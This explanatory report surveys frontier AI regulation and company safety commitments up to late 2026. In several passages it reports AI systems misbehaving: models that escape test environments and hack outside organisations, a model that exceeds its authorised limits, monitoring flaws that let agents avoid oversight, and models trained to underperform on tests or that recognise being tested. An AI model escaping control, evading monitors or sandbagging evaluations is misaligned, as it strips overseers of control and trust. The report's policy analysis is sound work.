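A developer can also get a capable model without repeating all the training. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The large model may have needed 10^26 FLOP, but only the small model's own training counts toward its compute total. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them. *Beyond Training* (2026), citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists other ways to stay below a compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a trained model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

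Extra computation at the time of use is a bigger challenge to this approach. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, and none of that thinking counts as training. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They also point out that a company could run hundreds of small models together, and that there is no good reason to assume this would be safer than running one large model.

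Ranking models by training computation can even place a weaker model above a stronger one. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. Epoch thought OpenAI had found it could gain more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another huge pre-training run. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. A law has to deal with such cases even if they are exceptions, and this may be one, since Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the pattern.

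In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues more broadly that thresholds suited a period when progress came from enormous training runs, because few companies could afford them and governments could easily identify those companies. If progress comes from other techniques, he expects many more companies to produce frontier models. This has not really happened at the very top, where Sexton counted only seven developers in May 2026. But there may be many companies just behind them, and these matter a good deal if the concern is any model that reaches a fixed level of danger.

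These workarounds have limits. A distilled model needs a capable model to learn from, and the first developer to reach a new ability usually has to do a lot of training. Letting a model think for longer costs money on every question, so a thief with a copied model and a few chips could not always match what the developer can do with a data centre. Compute thresholds are therefore much better for identifying the first developer to reach an ability than those who follow.

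### What capability tests can and cannot show

Testing a model's abilities seems like the obvious alternative, since they are much closer to what lawmakers care about. A capability threshold might, for example, apply to any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. It would cover small and large models alike and would not become outdated when training methods improved.

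The main drawback of testing is that some precautions have to start before there is a finished model to test. To stop thieves from copying a model, for example, its developer needs secure systems during training. Developers can test partly trained versions and forecast how the finished model will perform, but such forecasts are much less reliable than estimates of how much computation training will use.

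Success in a test is also stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into the test network clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have been given poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. The failures may also be due to chance. A model that fails all 12 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 22%, with 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.22)^12 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, an attacker who made a hundred attempts could expect about 22 successes. A reassuring result is even harder to trust when the model can recognise that it is being tested.

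Naming a specific benchmark in a statute is a bad idea because standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, quickly become outdated. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and cannot show which of them is more capable. A threshold of 90% might separate the most advanced model from the rest in one year and cover almost every new model two years later. Harder questions solve this for a while, but someone has to write them, keep them out of the training data and decide which score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold.

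Developers could also train a model to do worse on a particular test while leaving its general ability mostly intact, whereas cutting training compute usually makes the whole model weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. A duty to test would have to apply before anyone knew the result, so the law would still need another trigger to determine who has to test.

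There is also little agreement on where to set the thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no authoritative, universally accepted set for severe AI risk, although governments made defining them a goal at the Seoul summit of 2024. A law could instead limit the risk itself, for example by setting a maximum yearly chance of a disaster that kills a thousand people. Aviation regulators set a similar limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour, but they have decades of data on how aircraft fail, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. The forum, an industry body, sees capability thresholds as a compromise, because capability is more closely tied to risk than computation is and easier to measure than risk itself.

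### Regulating the company

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier rules should apply to large developers instead of individual models. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on computation alone.

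Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that much of the danger comes from how a company operates. It might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends on the company's other software and staff as well as on the model. Or it might own a highly capable agent that is weak in biology and a less capable model that is strong in it, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart. A rule that applied to one model at a time could miss all of these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug company can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory.

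An entity-based rule also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. These can arise when a duty applies to each new model, because developers constantly adjust and combine their models. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or using.

Companies might try to avoid the rule by splitting their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, for example in banking, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few large developers. This is convincing for companies based in the country that makes the law, but less so for a foreign developer whose accounts the authorities cannot inspect.

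A more serious objection is that small companies can build important models. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example and advise against general measures of company size. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by number of employees, while a huge retailer only experimenting with AI would look important. Spending on AI research is a better measure because it excludes the retailer's other business. California uses revenue, but a laboratory funded by investors that sells nothing could train a very powerful model without ever reaching the $500 million threshold.

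A spending threshold also becomes outdated. At g = 3, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost about $37 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread this widely, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. That seems right, but it means an entity-based trigger can only be part of the solution.

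The definition of AI research could cause as much argument as the counting of FLOP. The sample law refers to work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching typical human reasoning across many kinds of task. A company near the $1 billion spending limit would have a strong incentive to classify some of its projects as something else. This hardly matters for the largest developers, which spend far more than that, but it could matter for the next largest.

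### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds while accepting most of the criticism. They think a threshold should decide only which developers have to notify the authorities and examine their models more closely. The results of that examination should determine which safeguards are necessary, and developers should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be pointless. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a full assessment of a pollutant only if its concentration exceeds a set level.

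On this view, the measure doesn't have to be very accurate, but it must be cheap to apply, available early and hard to manipulate. Training compute does well on all three. Large training runs are expensive. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Developers therefore plan these runs carefully and can tell in advance whether they will cross the threshold. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission, proposes that developers notify the authorities when they commit the resources for pre-training.

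Many of the critics would accept this limited role for compute thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum calls them an initial filter "at best", and Bommasani and colleagues say they may work best as a filter, if lawmakers use them at all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute and capability thresholds as serving different purposes, so neither can replace the other. The disagreement is mostly about laws that rely on compute alone.

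But the defence works much better for false alarms than for misses. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer only has to do some paperwork and a few tests. If it misses a dangerous model, nobody has to run the tests that would reveal the danger. A first filter should therefore be broad, with duties light enough to make that acceptable. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. It is reasonable to ask 200 companies to submit a short notice, but probably not to ask them all to pay for a full outside audit.

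A law could go further and apply when any one of several conditions is met. The best combination would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would also let the regulator designate a smaller model based on published evidence of a dangerous ability, and it would include distilled versions of any model already covered. The results of capability tests would then determine how strict the rules should be. The number of users could be another condition for harms that grow with use, such as bias. The Joint Research Centre has published a proposal of this kind, though the number of users isn't known until after a model's release.

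This approach would give companies less certainty, particularly small ones that could not predict a designation. The regulator should have to give its reasons, and the developer should be able to rebut them with test results, as the EU already allows for models above its threshold. The American state laws need this change most because their threshold is ten times higher than the EU's and they have no other way to cover a model. A small model that learned to hack from a large one could stay outside these laws even after a test had shown that it can hack.

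## What must developers of general-purpose models do now?

Developers of the largest models must now report serious incidents and explain how they manage catastrophic risks. In the EU they must also test their models for severe dangers. But as of December 2026, no law in the EU or the US requires them to get official approval before releasing a model. The EU can fine a developer heavily and take a model off the market, whereas the American states rely mostly on publicity and fairly small fines. The main weakness in both the EU and the US is that officials receive most of the useful information on the day of release or later.

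To compare the laws, suppose an American company called Alder has revenue of $20 billion a year and offices in California, New York and Illinois. On 1 October 2026 it starts training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This takes about 87 days on 100,000 chips that can each perform a thousand trillion operations a second and run at 40% of full speed. Alder's own staff use the model from January to March 2027, and on 1 April Alder releases it worldwide.

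### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every developer has to keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties involves a safety test, and developers who release a model under a free, open-source licence are generally exempt from the first two.

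The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Alder's model took 30 times that, so Alder has to evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Alder also has to reduce any risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

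A developer must first notify the Commission, within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Alder can work this out from its training plan, so its notice is due by mid-October 2026 at the latest, more than five months before release. None of the American state laws gives officials such an early warning about a particular model. But the Commission learns little from the notice except that a large model is coming.

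The Act does not specify which tests to run or what counts as a good result. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

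If Alder signs, it must examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. It must set out in advance how much risk it would accept, and may go ahead with the model only if it stays within those limits. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless Alder can show that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or cannot find anyone qualified. The code would also give Alder two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the model, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

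The weak point is that Alder chooses its own limits. The AI Office sees them fairly early, because Alder has to hand over its safety framework within about five weeks of its first notice. But the report with the test results isn't due until release day, and in some cases Alder can send a short version first and the full one up to 15 working days later. Officials may therefore not discover that they disagree with Alder's conclusions until millions of people are using the model.

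It is less clear how far the EU rules cover the three months of internal deployment. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so Alder, which plans to release its model in the EU, should be assessing the risks from that point on. But a company that used its best model only internally could well be outside the Act.

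The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can also restrict a model or have the developer withdraw it. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, that is about $600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

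### California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so the binding American rules come from the states. Three states have adopted frontier AI laws that follow nearly the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Alder exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds that these laws share, so it must meet every duty in each law.

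California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines quite narrowly (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

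Alder must publish a framework that explains how it deals with such risks, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of internal deployment. The law leaves these choices to Alder, which could, for example, count a model as dangerous only if it can do something far beyond any existing model. But Alder breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework it has published. This makes it harder for companies to publish safety promises they don't intend to keep, though it also gives them a reason to promise less. They can also weaken a framework later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

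By the time it releases the model on 1 April, Alder must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. For the period of internal deployment, Alder must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that Alder specifies.

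Alder has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Alder can't retaliate against employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger to the Attorney General, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's fines, which are at most $1 million per violation, about what Alder earns in 26 minutes.

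Developers below the revenue line must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers, as do New York's penalties for the same failures. A well-funded laboratory with few sales could therefore ignore its reporting duties without risking these fines.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was much stricter about releases. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it required developers to test a model before deployment for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. They also had to check whether someone could use the model to develop another that would increase that risk, which matters more as models take over AI research. The March 2026 amendments, which brought in California's wording, dropped the testing duty.

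Some differences remain in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Alder has 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and the clock starts once it has good reason to believe one has happened. It has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" catastrophic risks, whereas in California it only has to describe how it "approaches" them. It also needs the state's agreement to change the schedule for its internal-use summaries. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The most important difference could be that state officials can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature.

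The timing of the internal-use summaries is less helpful. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says current state guidance allows developers 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter to submit them. Alder's summary for January to March is therefore due by 30 April. The summary is meant to inform officials about a model while it is still secret, but it could reach them four weeks after the model's release.

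Alder also has to register with New York by 1 January. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the same law, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's owners, offices and contact people, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Registered developers share the cost of the new state office that administers the law.

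Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Starting a year later, Alder must hire an independent third party every year to check that it complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law also covers the auditor's access and the publication of results (LegiScan, 2026, *IL SB0315*). The audits should make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it follows its framework. But a company could pass an audit by faithfully following a weak framework, and Alder's first audit would come at least nine months after the model's release.

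Alder's other duties in Illinois are familiar. It must report critical incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and send the agency regular summaries of risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same maximum fines as in New York. Cities and counties in Illinois can no longer make their own AI rules, so Alder has only one set of AI rules to follow in the state.

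The overlap between the three laws is probably less of a burden than it looks. Alder can write one framework and one release report that satisfy all three, and use New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so they would do much of this work anyway. The laws add a penalty for stopping, and they require any large developer that never started to do so.

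### China and South Korea

China has something closer to prior approval. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, officials check a chatbot's answers before it can launch. The rules have no compute threshold, and much of the checking concerns illegal or politically sensitive content, so a model that passes could still pose the dangers that worry California's legislators. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

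Alder would probably have to exclude China from its "worldwide" release, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If it did launch there, the authorities could suspend the service. The 2023 rules leave most penalties to other laws. Of these, the personal-data law sets the highest maximum fine, 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, but Alder would face that only for mishandling personal data.

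South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the American laws. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet further conditions, including a significant risk to people's lives, safety or rights. If Alder's model qualifies, Alder must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for responding to incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. That amount is too small to matter to a company of Alder's size, so the law depends on Alder's concern for its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

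### The White House accord

The most prominent federal document, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Despite its title, the accord mostly concerns ordinary frontier models. On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

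IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

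On paper, the accord goes further than the state laws in one respect. The outside auditor has to judge whether the safeguards work, which is harder and more useful than judging whether a company followed its own framework. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable. Alder could decline to sign without penalty. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would operate.

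The administration's main argument for a light approach is competition with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the signing, and he added that there would probably be no second place. If he is right, a rule that slows American developers could do the country far more harm than the accidents it prevents. The accord also treats safety as each company's responsibility. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

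Competition is a much stronger argument against rules that delay a release than against an audit that runs alongside the company's work. A yearly audit would take some of Alder's money and staff time but need not delay any model. The better argument for the accord is speed, which is a good reason to start with promises but a weak one for leaving them unenforceable. Six companies could sign a page of promises in an afternoon, whereas the duties in New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, do not begin until January 2027.

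In a June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity, Trump asked for government access to advanced models before release, which the state laws do not require. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period is a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Alder would therefore let officials try its model from about 1 March.

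### Enforcement and gaps

As of December 2026, California's law has been in force for eleven months, and no public enforcement case under it has come to light. The Commission does not seem to have announced a fine against a general-purpose developer either, but it has been able to impose fines for only four months. New York is preparing for enforcement. Its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

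The lack of cases could mean that companies are complying or that nobody is checking very closely. Outsiders can't easily tell, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential in California. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of the incidents, without naming the companies. The secrecy is useful because a detailed account of a security failure could help the next attacker, but it also makes it hard to judge whether the law is working.

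Events in 2026 suggest that the American definition of an incident is too narrow. That summer, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Under SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt. Other harm generally counts only if it reaches the catastrophic scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably argue that a break-in with no casualties and modest damage falls outside all these categories.

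OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model bypassing another organisation's security and exposing its confidential information. The request is sensible, and the law should also require developers to report these incidents. If reports are required only after injuries, the warnings most useful for preventing those injuries are lost.

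The state laws also lack a minimum standard for safety. A New York bill, in committee since May 2026 according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), would have the state set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. Without such standards, Alder can follow every American rule and still release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as its framework allows the release and its report is truthful. EU rules handle this better because they require developers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can challenge a developer's judgement.

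But the largest gap is before release. Alder's model exists for three months before the public sees it, and during that time Alder does not have to give its full test results to any official in the EU or the three states. A useful first step would be to make Alder send the regulator its release report a month early. The regulator would then have time to ask questions and, where the law allows, use its other powers, though it would not have to approve anything. Developers would object that a month is a long time in this industry and that they often change a model until the last moment. But they could send updates, and much of the work would fit into the period when their own staff are already using the model. It would be harder to find officials who can understand the report and act on it within a month.

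The table shows what each law or agreement can require for a model like Alder's.

| Law or agreement | Publication | Incident reports | Testing | Outside audit | Removal from the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes | No, but the code normally requires outside evaluators | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Framework and release report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only under the developer's own framework | No | No |
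| New York's RAISE Act | Framework and release report | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Only under the developer's own framework | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Framework, release report and audit results | 72 hours | Only under the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Labels on AI-generated content | For illegal content | Security assessment before public launch | No | Yes |
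| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notice to users that they are dealing with AI | The developer needs a system for handling incidents | Risk assessment | No | The ministry can order a violation to stop |
| White House accord | No | No | Promised | Promised | No |

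## Do companies tighten their own safeguards when a capability line is reached?

Companies usually tighten their safeguards if the new ones are affordable and let them keep working. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added protections when a model came close to a dangerous ability, sometimes before they were sure it had one. Their promises to stop have been less dependable. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, before reaching the capability levels that would most likely have required a pause. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, but both pauses were short and OpenAI itself decided when to restart.

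### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to adopt a named safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a named capability. For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It tests each new model, perhaps by comparing how well novices do with and without the model's help. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to filter out dangerous answers and protect the model from theft. If those safeguards aren't ready, it holds the model back or stops developing it.

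Tying safeguards to capability thresholds spares companies from paying for heavy protections on harmless models. It also lets people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive agree on what to do if it does. The Frontier Model Forum adds that some safeguards take a long time to prepare, and that companies would decide on safeguards ad hoc if they didn't set thresholds in advance.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, so eight of the twenty companies had not yet published one. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Some of the wording is loose. xAI's policy, for instance, outlines thresholds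 and procedures that the company "may utilize".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably provides the clearest case of an if-then commitment working as intended. The policy sorts safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and the company first applied level 3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could. Level 3 required better security, as well as programs called classifiers that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the policy's version 3.0 that it could meet these requirements at reasonable cost.

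But the company had narrowed the security standard eight days before it took effect. Anthropic's (2026) list of policy versions shows that the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. From 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it mattered because an employee with access to the model is one of the more plausible thieves.

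Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each capability level to the safeguards that would keep risk acceptable. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic was supposed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but that is much weaker than a promise to do so.

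Anthropic's main reason was that its thresholds had turned out ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, though passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

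Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in by this stage, but the US government had moved towards promoting growth and competitiveness instead.

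The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. Anthropic must also publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. These reports could tell the public more than the old policy did. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had basically given up on hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments it found reasonable.

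Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem, since it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. But the promise to stop was meant for cases in which a safeguard proved too hard to build. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic dropped the promise as it appeared to be nearing the next threshold, full automation of a junior AI researcher's work. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

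### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping novices to make known biological weapons. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft during development and have safeguards against misuse before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no real precedent. At that level the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

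| Date | Level and model | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | High in biology, ChatGPT agent | Monitors that block dangerous biological answers, and bans for users who keep asking |
| February 2026 | High in cyber, GPT-5.3-Codex | Automated monitoring for hacking, and fuller access for security professionals who pass a check |
| September 2026 | Critical in cyber, GPT-6 Astra | Full hacking abilities for a small group of testers only, a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and tighter controls on use inside OpenAI |

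OpenAI treated both High designations as precautions because it lacked definitive evidence that the models had crossed the capability line. A cautious company should handle an unclear test this way, and the safeguards did not stop OpenAI from releasing either model.

The Critical designation was a harder test of whether OpenAI would tighten its safeguards. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach this level, and it paused internal work that did not meet its new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later.

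*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. The revision may well be an improvement, since it followed a real failure, and the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation OpenAI needs. But OpenAI was rewriting the rules while the first model to reach the framework's strictest level was waiting for release, and no outsider had to approve the changes.

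### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

OpenAI's first training pause came in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. For two weeks, the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

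The second pause began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training all of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training restarted 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, so OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. Even a short pause can therefore be useful if the company has a specific problem to work on.

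It is less clear whether the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations had not verified this.

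OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites this as an example of holding a model back until it meets the company's standards. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by early December, so the delay was fairly short.

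Most of these decisions followed an incident or worrying behaviour rather than a model reaching a capability threshold. When METR compared the policies, OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. None of these categories quite fits a model that ignores its limits, which was the problem with GPT-6.1. A framework based only on what a model can do will miss some reasons to stop it, so companies also need thresholds for what it tends to do.

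Anthropic has also paused, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. It postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model's behaviour match what its developers intend). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also says it moved more than 100 employees from capability work to safety and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that the company has put general release of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.

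### The limits of slowing down alone

The delay followed a public campaign by Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down enough for safety work to catch up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under his three-step plan, developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states.

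Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Today's models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use a pause to study real failures. He thinks even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the idea. But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a model it would delay. Anthropic's six-week delay at least partly answers that complaint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

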